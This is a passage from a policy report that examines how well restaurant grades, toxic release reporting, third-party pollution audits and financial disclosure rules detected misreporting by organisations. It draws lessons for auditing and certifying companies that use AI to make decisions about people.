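Nobody in this dispute re-examined the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and Ho and colleagues say that they have no evidence against them. I would still trust the revenue finding more, because it comes from tax records and restaurants without cards served as a comparison. The hospital figures were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens and not just more lenient inspectors. Without them, that conclusion rests mostly on the ventilation and the walls. Ho (2012) also points out in *Fudging the Nudge* that Los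 Angeles was cracking down in other ways. The county hired twenty more inspectors, closed restaurants at three times the previous rate and required managers to hold a certificate in food handling, so some of the improvement may owe more to the fear of closure than to the letter grade.

### Inspectors in San Diego and New York

If customers respond to letter grades, a restaurant that doesn't want to improve its hygiene has reason to try to influence the inspector instead. Ho analysed over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions other than Los Angeles, focusing on San Diego and New York.

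San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. In late 2011, 8,933 restaurants there had an A, eight had a B and none had a C. Clean kitchens may explain many of the As, but they can't easily explain why 703 restaurants had scored exactly 90 and only two had scored 89. One inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that he or she usually gave a warning instead of a B at 89, although some colleagues would give the B. Owners could also pay for a new inspection, and restaurants that scored below 90 were typically back above it within a week.

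In San Diego, a restaurant's score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its next score, so a restaurant with a 99 was probably cleaner than one with a 90, even though both had an A.

New York introduced grades in July 2010 and had the opposite problem. Its grades varied a good deal, but a restaurant's score accounted for less than 2% of the variation in its score at the next comparable inspection. Scores count violation points, so lower is better, and anything under 14 is an A. Over three rounds of inspection and reinspection, a falafel shop in Greenwich Village scored 59, 5, 16, 9, 27 and 26. Some of this variation is expected, since a kitchen looks different during the lunch rush than at four in the afternoon, but the same is true in San Diego.

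In 2009 New York City's comptroller, its chief auditor, reported that some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others 50, although the city supposedly assigned them to restaurants at random. Ho argues that they differed because New York's rules left them too much choice. For a badly maintained surface that doesn't touch food, a New York inspector could give two to five points, while a San Diego inspector deducted one.

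Ho found no discernible fall in foodborne illness after New York introduced grades. He also found that grading led inspectors to spend more time settling the grades of low-risk restaurants and less time on the restaurants that posed the greatest danger.

New York's restaurants also had several ways to avoid showing a bad grade. A restaurant that missed an A got a second inspection about a month later, and only the second counted toward its grade. If it missed an A again, the owner could post a "grade pending" sign until a hearing, and most did. Several pizzerias, a bagel shop and a Dunkin' Donuts franchise registered as supermarkets or wholesalers, which fall under a state agency that doesn't issue the city's grades.

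The scores were so erratic that many clean restaurants must have had good reason to contest theirs, which makes it hard to tell honest appeals from delaying tactics. Some restaurants may have paid inspectors for better grades. In 1988, long before the letter grades, 28 of New York's 70 inspectors were charged with extortion, and a Los Angeles inspector was later caught on camera asking for $200 in exchange for an A.

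### Diners and decision subjects

Despite these faults, the grade cards had one great advantage with restaurants that did not want to disclose, because restaurants did not write their own grades. An inspector collected the facts, at a random time in Los Angeles and without notice in New York. A Los Angeles owner who wanted an extra inspection paid the county $161 for it, whereas a company can hire its own auditor.

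People subject to AI decisions rarely get anything comparable. If the threshold insurer's patients learn why it rejected their claims, they learn it from the insurer. In the equivalent of a kitchen inspection, an official would arrive without warning, pull several hundred rejected claims from the files and have independent doctors read them. This should work on the threshold insurer, because the doctors would find valid claims among the rejected ones whatever the managers said about their model. But the insurer would have far more money at stake than a restaurant, and its lawyers would contest a result just short of a passing grade. San Diego's 703 restaurants with scores of exactly 90 suggest that the official might then pass the insurer if she had any room for judgement.

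Diners also see the card at the door, before they order. A patient learns how an insurer treats claims after paying premiums and falling ill, and a job applicant or borrower usually learns about the model, if at all, when they are refused. Someone choosing a chatbot could read its grade before using it, so a Los Angeles-style card would suit chatbots much better than systems that make decisions about people.

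The biggest difference is probably that the people affected can't go elsewhere. A diner who dislikes a C can eat next door, and the restaurant loses the sale that evening. The threshold insurer's patients can't do that, nor can defendants or benefit claimants whose court or welfare office uses a risk score. A grade for the insurer would work only if employers saw it when renewing their contracts and cared more about the wrongful rejections than about the lower premiums those rejections help pay for.

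## What did public reporting of toxic releases achieve?

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a public, yearly record of how much of certain poisonous chemicals each covered factory releases into the air, water and ground. Like the restaurant owner with the warm fridge, a factory owner may know about the pollution and put off the repair to save money. But factories report their own figures, whereas inspectors graded the Los Angeles restaurants, so the inventory is a test of what disclosure can do when the discloser supplies the facts.

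### How the inventory works

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Fung and colleagues put the toll at more than 2,000 dead and more than 100,000 injured. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release the following year, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which dealt mainly with preparing for chemical accidents. The requirement to report routine releases was added to the act as a hasty compromise.

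*EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program* (Peach, 1991) explained the rules to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A manufacturer had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, made, imported or processed more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of any one of more than 300 listed chemicals, or used more than 10,000 pounds of one. Manufacturers had successfully lobbied to keep the amounts of each chemical they used out of the reports, and to be allowed to estimate their releases by methods they could change without notice.

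More than 19,000 factories filed over 74,000 reports for the first deadline, 1 July 1988, according to EPA (2015). The agency publishes the figures for each factory and chemical. The inventory now covers more than 650 chemicals. EPA's *Air Pollutant Report Help* still describes the calculation methods as "not prescriptive" and warns that accuracy varies widely.

The inventory sets no limit on releases. A factory that truthfully reports releasing a million pounds of a chemical has met its reporting duty, so any pressure to release less has to come from people who read the figure.

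### What followed publication

Reported releases fell by nearly half in just over a decade, and federal officials later called the inventory one of the country's most successful environmental regulations. Some executives promised large cuts as soon as reporting began. Peach told the senators that one chemical company, listed in the first reports among the top air polluters, planned to cut its emissions by almost 90% by 1992. Companies could have made such cuts earlier, so either the cuts were cheaper than managers had assumed or managers now expected the pollution to cost them more.

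Many companies' share prices dropped after national news outlets covered the first toxic release figures, though Fung and colleagues describe investors' reaction as short-lived.

Neighbours of the polluting facilities mostly did not react to the reports. GAO polled residents of three counties with high emissions, and between 54% and 60% did not know that the data were public, although at least 69% wanted to know more about local pollution. Private citizens made up only 8% of the online database's users in its first 15 months. One study that Fung and colleagues cite found that the reports had very little effect on house prices.

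Legislators and regulators were the most important readers of the toxic release figures. Sponsors of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act used the figures to argue that the government needed to regulate more air pollutants, and Massachusetts and Oregon used them to pass stricter laws. Fung and colleagues think that companies cut their releases partly because they expected such regulation.

Regulation makes it hard to say how much of the fall in toxic releases the inventory caused. In *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, Fraas and Egorenkov (2018) studied five of the costliest air toxics rules that EPA issued under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. They estimate that printing and paper plants made important reductions between the publication of the rules and the date they took effect. Legal requirements therefore deserve some of the credit. The inventory contributed indirectly, since it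 helped to get the amendments passed, but those plants were then cutting releases to meet a legal limit and no longer just in response to publicity.

### How a reported figure can fall without the pollution

A factory has to report its releases of a chemical only if it handles more than a threshold amount, so its reported releases can fall to zero while its actual releases barely change. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000 of them. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, which is below the threshold, and releases the same proportion, about 3,770 pounds. It no longer has to report, so the inventory loses all 4,000 pounds, although the neighbours breathe in almost as much as before. The factory has broken no rule and may not have been thinking about the threshold.

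A factory can also switch to an estimation method that gives lower figures, or replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one. Fung and colleagues report that some of the recorded decreases reflected only changes in reporting procedures, and that the substitutes were not always less toxic. The inventory totals releases by weight without adjusting for toxicity, so a factory could lower its total by releasing a smaller amount of a more toxic chemical.

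GAO estimated that at least 36% of the facilities required to report for 1988 never did. By March 1990 EPA's regional offices had identified 403 of them, issued 209 complaints and resolved 68. The non-reporters probably accounted for a smaller share of releases than of facilities, because an enforcement programme in Minnesota found that those there tended to be smaller polluters.

EPA checked almost none of the reports it received. Its regional offices had reviewed data from 27 of more than 19,000 facilities and found underestimates, overestimates and missing reports. Regional officials blamed some of the errors on confusing chemical trade names. Officials preferred to use their few inspectors to find facilities that had not reported, which was sensible, but a factory that filed a false report had very little to fear.

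### Reports against measurements

Most factories estimate their emissions with an *emissions factor*, an average rate for a type of process. For example, if a boiler burns 3,000 gallons of oil a day and the factor is five pounds of carbon monoxide per thousand gallons, its estimated emissions are 15 pounds a day. An old or badly maintained boiler may emit more. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2001), which covers plants' emissions reports under the Clean Air Act, not the inventory, found that plants relied on direct measurement for only about 4% of their figures.

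When somebody measured, the result could be far higher than the company's own figure. A steel mill estimated that one furnace emitted 31 tons of a pollutant a year, but a later test put the figure at 94 tons. At 17 refineries, the companies reported leaks at 1.3% of the valves, pumps and other points that could leak, while EPA's investigators found leaks at 5%.

None of this proves that the companies lied, because multiplying fuel use by EPA's own factor is an accepted method. But most states charged large plants a fee for each ton they reported, $28 on average, so a plant that suspected its true emissions were higher than its estimate had a reason not to measure them. Choosing not to measure resembles the wilful blindness of the managers who cancelled the review of rejected claims, except that the rules permit it.

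Plants have even more reason to misreport their pollution when high figures can bring a penalty. GAO's *Environmental Enforcement* (1993) examined two programmes, for wastewater and hazardous waste, that rely on companies' own samples to show they are within legal limits. Inspectors in 21 of the 33 states that answered its wastewater survey did not routinely review how plants took the samples. Few states trained inspectors to detect fraud. An earlier GAO review found cases where officials suspected operators of drinking water systems of falsifying samples to hide contamination.

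The number of faults regulators found also depended heavily on how thoroughly they checked. In one state that GAO visited for the 2001 report, the regional office with the most detailed reviews estimated that at least 80% of emissions reports had problems worth raising with the plant, while the least thorough office estimated 10%.

The best-known estimate of the gap between reported and actual releases comes from Houston. Texas regulators measured hydrocarbons in the city's air, compared them with what local plants had reported, and calculated how much the reported figures would have to increase to match. *Who's Counting?* (2004), by the campaign group Environmental Integrity Project and a Houston clean-air association, applied these corrections to the 2001 inventory reports of refineries and chemical plants across the country.

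| Chemical | Reported (million pounds) | Corrected (million pounds) | Corrected ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 5.9 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,3-Butadiene | 2.1 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Ethylene | 23.9 | 123.6 | 5.2 |
| Toluene | 71.5 | 117.5 | 1.6 |
| All ten chemicals studied | 272.1 | 605.9 | 2.2 |

The campaigners say in their summary that emissions were four to five times higher than reported, which is roughly right for the worst chemicals but about double the ratio for all ten combined. The extrapolation from Houston is also bold, since plants elsewhere may leak less. Even so, the corrections would put 14 plants among the 50 largest air polluters that were not there under the official figures, so anyone who used the inventory to compare plants could have worried about the wrong ones.

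*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with EPA's air monitors over time. The large drops in air emissions that firms reported did not always coincide with similar drops at the monitors. The paper also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against a pattern known as Benford's law. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals, though the test can't show whether the numbers were invented or just careless guesses.

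More recent comparisons suggest that the information available to the public still understates toxic air pollution. Padilla, Peters and colleagues compared measured and modelled concentrations of 79 hazardous air pollutants at 489 US monitoring sites. The measurements were higher in 74% of comparisons, and the median measurement was twice the model's estimate. This is weaker evidence about factories than the Houston study, because model error or emissions from other sources could also explain the gap.

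In response to a ProPublica investigation (2025), EPA acknowledged a "discrepancy" between self-reported emissions and monitoring data. Records showed that coke manufacturers and chemical plants emitted far more than they had estimated, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution. Real Emissions Are Far Worse*. EPA had written rules that would have made more than 130 plants install air monitors, but the Trump administration halted the rules and invited companies to apply for two-year exemptions. An industry that objects to monitoring can thus still avoid it after evidence against its estimates becomes public.

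The inventory sometimes overstates emissions too. ProPublica once found data in it that wrongly suggested dangerous emissions, flagrant misconduct and a regulator that had done nothing. A company would have little reason to invent pollution that made it look bad, so this was presumably a mistake, and it had been on a public website without causing any outcry.

EPA checks the inventory today by contacting certain facilities each year about suspicious entries and comparing their figures with what they report to its other programmes. These checks should catch a misplaced decimal point, but they would not catch a plant that used the same low estimate in all its reports.

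### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

The inventory lacked an outside auditor for each plant, but since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly outside audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, sample air and water, and send their findings to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

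But each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors could hardly have taken all the samples for 24,000. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Industry had sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

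The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
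3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

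Towards the end, the researchers also sent the same colleges to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions. Auditors reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found 59% over it.

Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell there. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Auditors also reported some very clean plants as barely compliant, probably because writing down the usual number was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

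The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid it. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

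An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was clearest for water pollution (0.30), while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to about 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine.

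The share of readings within the legal limits barely moved, because almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The way the regulator enforced the limits explains this well. It punished plants when it had evidence, and in the year before the study it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten, but it kept its harshest measures for extreme cases. More than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times a limit were closure warnings or disconnections, compared with fewer than 10% for plants less than one and a half times over. So a plant slightly over the limit could let an auditor report it honestly and keep operating.

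### What verification adds

Gujarat's reform raised the chance of detection, which is only half of what makes a plant stop polluting in the small model of the operator's choice. The other half is the penalty, and the regulator already had penalties that cost the worst polluters more than they saved by polluting. If the regulator had never closed a plant, better audits would probably have led to accurate reports and the same pollution.

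The Toxics Release Inventory reached the press, investors and Congress, and its first figures alarmed many of them. Public anger gave factories a reason to pollute less, but they could lower their estimates instead. Verification would have made that harder and allowed researchers to say how much of the reported fall in releases was real.

Outside auditors are not enough to ensure accurate reporting. Gujarat had auditors throughout, and under the old system their signatures made false figures look official. The regulator knew how little the reports were worth and filed them without much review, but a member of the public might well have believed an auditor's certificate. The audited party hired its own auditor in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, so anyone assessing the audits that AI laws require should look first at who picks and pays the auditor.

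The experiment can't show which of its four parts mattered most, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other, because a flat fee from a central pool does little if plants can still shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors can still profit from leniency if back-checks are the only change. The experiment also ran for only two years, and the researchers concede that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors too. Roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report in any one year, and the new system did not clearly change that. The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

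If the Gujarat design were applied to the threshold insurer, the regulator would assign the doctors who review rejected claims, pay them from a levy on all insurers, and have a second group re-read a fifth of the files. This would be easier than measuring smoke in one respect, because a claim file doesn't change between reviews. But two honest doctors may disagree about whether a treatment was necessary, whereas any competent technician can measure the true concentration of soot. If the first group's pay depended on agreeing with the second, its doctors might learn to guess the second group's answers. The back-checks would work best on claims that nearly every doctor would approve, and an insurer that knew this could concentrate its wrongful rejections on the debatable ones.

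## What did financial disclosure achieve against deliberate fraud?

Lawmakers wrote the financial disclosure rules, unlike those on restaurant grades and toxic releases, on the assumption that some filers would lie. A company that invents profits can sell its shares for more than they are worth, and its managers can collect bonuses for the false profits. US companies that sell shares to the public must therefore publish audited accounts and file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator Congress created in 1934 after the 1929 stock market crash. Congress has since added further defences, mostly after scandals.

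### Seven defences against a company that lies

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard accounts | All companies report the same items under the same rules, so an odd figure stands out |
| Outside audit | An accounting firm tests the accounts against invoices, bank balances and stock before signing them |
| Personal certification | The chief executive and the finance chief sign every quarterly and annual report |
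| Criminal penalties | An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison |
| Private lawsuits | Investors can sue together over losses that a false statement caused |
| Short sellers and analysts | Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and profit if the price falls; analysts study companies for investors |
| Paid whistleblowers | The SEC pays informants a share of the money it collects because of them |

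In the small model of the operator's choice, auditors, short sellers and whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, *d*, while prison and lawsuits raise the extra penalty for concealment, *F*. Securities law also limits opaque transparency, because it forbids leaving out an important fact if that makes the rest of a report misleading.

The certification rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is aimed at wilful blindness. The chief executive and finance chief must vouch for the company's financial reports and for the internal controls that are supposed to bring errors to their attention. This makes it harder, though not impossible, for them to plead that nobody told them. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the rule. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, and several testified against him, but a jury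 acquitted him in 2005.

### Whether investors gained

Economists doubted for decades that disclosure rules helped. George Stigler, in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from around 1950, when companies had to register them with the SEC. Relative to the market, buyers of the later issues did not do significantly better. Their returns did vary less, which a defender of the SEC could take as a sign of fewer disasters, but Stigler thought it meant fewer risky companies were coming to market. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman disputed his calculations the same year.

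George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) examined the 1934 law that made companies on the stock exchanges report regularly. Some companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published their sales figures, and others began only when the law forced them to. If compulsory disclosure had given investors anything valuable, the second group's shares should have reacted differently from the first group's. Benston found no measurable difference. But most of these companies already published balance sheets and profits, so the law added little to the information investors had.

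A better test came from companies that had been disclosing much less. Until 1964, the 1934 rules covered only companies listed on exchanges and exempted those whose shares dealers traded "over the counter". That year Congress extended the rules to the larger exempt companies. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the newly covered companies with listed ones that had complied for 30 years. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, shares of the most affected companies rose 11.5% to 22.1% more than comparable listed shares. They gained about 3.5% in the weeks around when they announced that they had begun to comply.

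Those gains are large, and they make Stigler and Benston look too pessimistic, at least about companies that had disclosed little. But the gains don't show that fraud fell. The three economists think disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' returns, and they couldn't tell how much of the gain was value that outside shareholders had recovered from insiders. For this report, such a transfer would be a good result, because it would mean disclosure had stopped managers from enriching themselves at shareholders' expense.

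### Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, had audited accounts, well-paid analysts and thousands of attentive investors. Its finance chief ran partnerships that kept debts and losses off the company's books. The annual reports mentioned the partnerships in footnotes that very few readers could follow.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, signed off on Enron's accounts. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Investors could see these fees, but disclosing them did not remove the conflict of interest. Senate investigators later found that 16 of the 17 analysts who covered Enron still recommended its shares in October 2001.

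The short seller James Chanos read Enron's public filings, couldn't make sense of the profits, and began betting against the company in late 2000. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman about the accounting in August 2001, but the company already knew about it. Enron admitted on 22 October that the SEC was asking about its partnerships, and filed for bankruptcy six weeks later.

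Chanos could profit from his doubts without proving fraud in court, so he had a reason to read footnotes that other people skipped. That incentive is weaker when the shares are expensive to borrow or the price might keep rising for years before anyone else notices the problem.

### Who finds the fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined who exposed each reported fraud between 1996 and 2004 in US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the SEC 6%. Others, including analysts and sometimes the company itself, exposed the rest. The published version revised these shares by a few percentage points.

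The two bodies responsible for checking the accounts found about a fifth of the frauds. Industry regulators, who oversee matters such as drug safety and electricity prices, found nearly as many without looking for false accounts. After Sarbanes-Oxley, the share of cases found by those with an explicit mandate to detect fraud rose from 35% to slightly more than half.

These shares cover only the frauds that somebody exposed. They leave out frauds prevented when an auditor refuses to sign a false figure and makes the company correct it, or when the SEC's existence deters executives. The 6% share is therefore a poor measure of the SEC's worth, though it is a reason not to rely on a regulator to discover fraud unaided.

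Employees had the information but usually suffered for using it. Dyck and colleagues reported in the published study that 82% of named whistleblowers said the company had fired them, pushed them out or cut their responsibilities. *Business Ethics* magazine quoted their conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing", except when they know of fraud against the government and can bring a *qui tam* suit. In such a suit, the employee sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered.

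Such suits are common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no sign that the chance of a reward brought more frivolous suits. Reputation was a weaker motive, except for journalists working on large cases.

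### How much stays hidden

Counting exposed frauds can't show how many went undetected, but Arthur Andersen's collapse made an estimate possible. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) reasoned that after Enron, many people had a motive to examine Andersen's other clients. New auditors were taking over the accounts, short sellers and journalists were looking for the next scandal, and the clients' own directors wanted to clear their names. None of the clients could have expected this scrutiny when they decided whether to cheat.

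The share of companies that get caught equals the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance of being caught. The estimate needs two assumptions:

1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies.
2. After the collapse, the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them.

If both assumptions hold, the share of former Andersen clients caught committing fraud equals the true rate of fraud among all companies. Dividing the share of other companies caught by that rate gives the chance that a fraudulent company is caught in normal times. The researchers looked at frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, using four measures of misconduct. The counts in this table are calculated from the totals and ratios they report.

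| Sign of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities-fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

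The first row covers only 21 frauds, but the second covers 168 and gives almost the same estimate. Pooling the frauds in these two rows, which the new auditors were best placed to uncover, gives the headline estimate that about a third of frauds come to light (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%).

The first assumption held up in several checks. Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000. The researchers also repeated the exercise for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and found no statistically significant gap between the two groups. The second assumption is surely false, since some frauds must have escaped even this scrutiny, and that error makes the estimate of the hidden share too low. Another error could make it too high. Nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that calmer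 auditors would have let pass, in which case some of the extra cases would be borderline accounting rather than fraud that Andersen had missed.

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives the paper's best-known figure, that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud each year. Using the ratio for lawsuits, 0.47, would give about 7%, the bottom of the paper's range of 7% to 14%. Misreported accounts are much more common, at an estimated 41% of companies a year.

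"Fraud" here means alleged fraud. US law requires an intentional falsehood that matters to investors, and Dyck and colleagues could not establish intent because companies settled all of these cases before a verdict. Directors' insurance doesn't cover executives convicted in court, which gives them a strong reason to settle. Even in the field of law most concerned with deliberate lies, outsiders rarely get an official finding that anyone lied.

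In the small model, if the detection rate is one third, *C* and *F* together must exceed three times the gain before concealment stops being worthwhile. The researchers estimate that fraud costs shareholders 1.6% of the value of US public companies a year, or $830 billion in 2021. On their figures, Sarbanes-Oxley would repay its compliance costs if it stopped just one company in a hundred from starting a fraud.

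### Paying insiders

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has had to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The payments come from a fund financed by violators' penalties, so honest companies and taxpayers pay nothing.

| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | People paid | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | over $255 million |
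| 2025 | 48 | over $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million |

The figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Those for the latest year come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, a summary by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The total varies widely from year to year because one large case can dominate it. The 2026 recovery followed a first quarter in which the SEC rejected all 24 award claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

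An award comes only after a successful case, so it reflects tips and investigations from earlier years. The reward a whistleblower can expect for a tip today depends on how many cases the SEC will bring, and that number is falling. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. An employee weighing her job against a possible reward will probably care about the number of cases, even though, as the SEC points out, it is an incomplete measure of how well the agency enforces the law.

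The SEC pays whistleblowers who took part in the fraud, which matters because they may be the only witnesses to a well-hidden scheme. However, it cut four awards in 2025 because the whistleblower had participated, and eight because the whistleblower had waited too long. Smaller awards are normally set at the full 30%. Employees need not report to their own company first, as Watkins did in a memo that had little effect.

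The SEC's whistleblower program also has drawbacks. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. It turned down 275 people who claimed awards. One whistleblower who identified witnesses and helped staff understand complicated transactions received nothing because the SEC had not managed to collect any money from the offender. Some of the whistleblowers who shared an award of about $12 million had suffered hardship for reporting. These figures don't measure how many frauds the prospect of a reward has prevented.

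### The same mine-safety records in a different place

The clearest evidence that it matters who reads a disclosure comes from coal and metal mines. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to require mine owners that file with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine inspectorate already published every mine's record on its website, so the law repeated those facts in a document that investors read and the chief executive signs.

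Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Inspectors' citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the SEC filers' mines, relative to the others. Output per worker also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies made changes that took time and did not just change their paperwork.

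Companies report their own injuries, so some of that 13% could be under-reporting. Citations are harder to fake because an inspector writes them. The disaster itself is another possible explanation, since it made everyone more careful. It should have affected private mine owners as well, but it may have frightened large listed companies more.

Putting safety citations in financial reports likely made mines safer in two ways. Investors seem to have reacted to the citations, judging by changes in share prices and fund holdings, even though the records were already public. The requirement may also have brought the citations to the attention of directors who had never asked for them. If so, part of the improvement came from informing the company, as with the misread billing code, and is weaker evidence of how disclosure affects owners who already knew and didn't mind.

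The mine inspectorate's 2011 investigation found that Massey had noted hazards in its internal production books but left them out of the official books that inspectors saw. An annual report based on the official books would have repeated the omissions. A jury later convicted Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break safety rules, but acquitted him of the charges over what the company had told investors about safety.

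### What an AI regime could copy

Four of the seven parts would transfer to the threshold insurer without much trouble. Standard accounts would make every insurer count rejected claims the same way, so none could file a third of them under "other" any longer. The outside audit would be the doctors' review of rejected claims, and Enron is one more reason not to let the insurer pick or pay the doctors.

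Certification may be the most useful of the four. A named executive would sign a statement that the company had checked a sample of rejected claims by hand, that the result was as reported, and that nobody had set the threshold to reject valid claims. This would be a small burden for an honest insurer, and in the threshold case it would force somebody senior either to lie in writing or to ask questions. Certification has no force without the fourth part, criminal penalties. The statement must also be precise enough that it could be shown to be false, and most AI systems do not yet have an agreed equivalent of "profit".

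Paying whistleblowers a share of fines, such as 30%, would work for AI only if the fines were large. A regulator that can't fine the insurer has no money to share with an analyst who reports the threshold. Existing AI rules don't offer such rewards. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, for instance, protects employees who report serious dangers but doesn't pay them.

Short sellers, analysts and investors' lawsuits work on behalf of people with money in the company, who are the victims in an accounting fraud. The threshold insurer's shareholders benefit from the threshold, and an analyst who discovered it might well recommend the shares. The insurer's patients have no share price that falls when bad news comes out and no analysts working for them, and each has lost too little to hire a lawyer alone.

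Accounting fraud also tends to come to light eventually, because invented profits produce no cash and hidden debts come due, as Enron's did. The insurer keeps real money from 10,000 rejected claims, so it can continue rejecting claims for as long as nobody outside objects.

Investors sometimes police harm to other people by accident. About 35% of the securities frauds in the original whistleblower study were failures to disclose some other breach of the law. When prosecutors charged the auction house Sotheby's with price fixing, its shareholders sued because it had not told them that much of its revenue depended on the price fixing. If the insurer is a listed company and its rejections are illegal, its shareholders could sue on the same grounds once the scheme collapsed. That threat gives the managers another reason to stop, but the damages would go to the shareholders, and the patients would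 have to claim their money separately.

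## Can an explanation of an AI decision reveal what the operator intended?

Hygiene grades, toxic release reports and audited accounts all describe an organisation as a whole. People usually ask an AI operator to explain a single decision, and the operator chooses the method that produces the explanation.

### One refused loan and several true reasons

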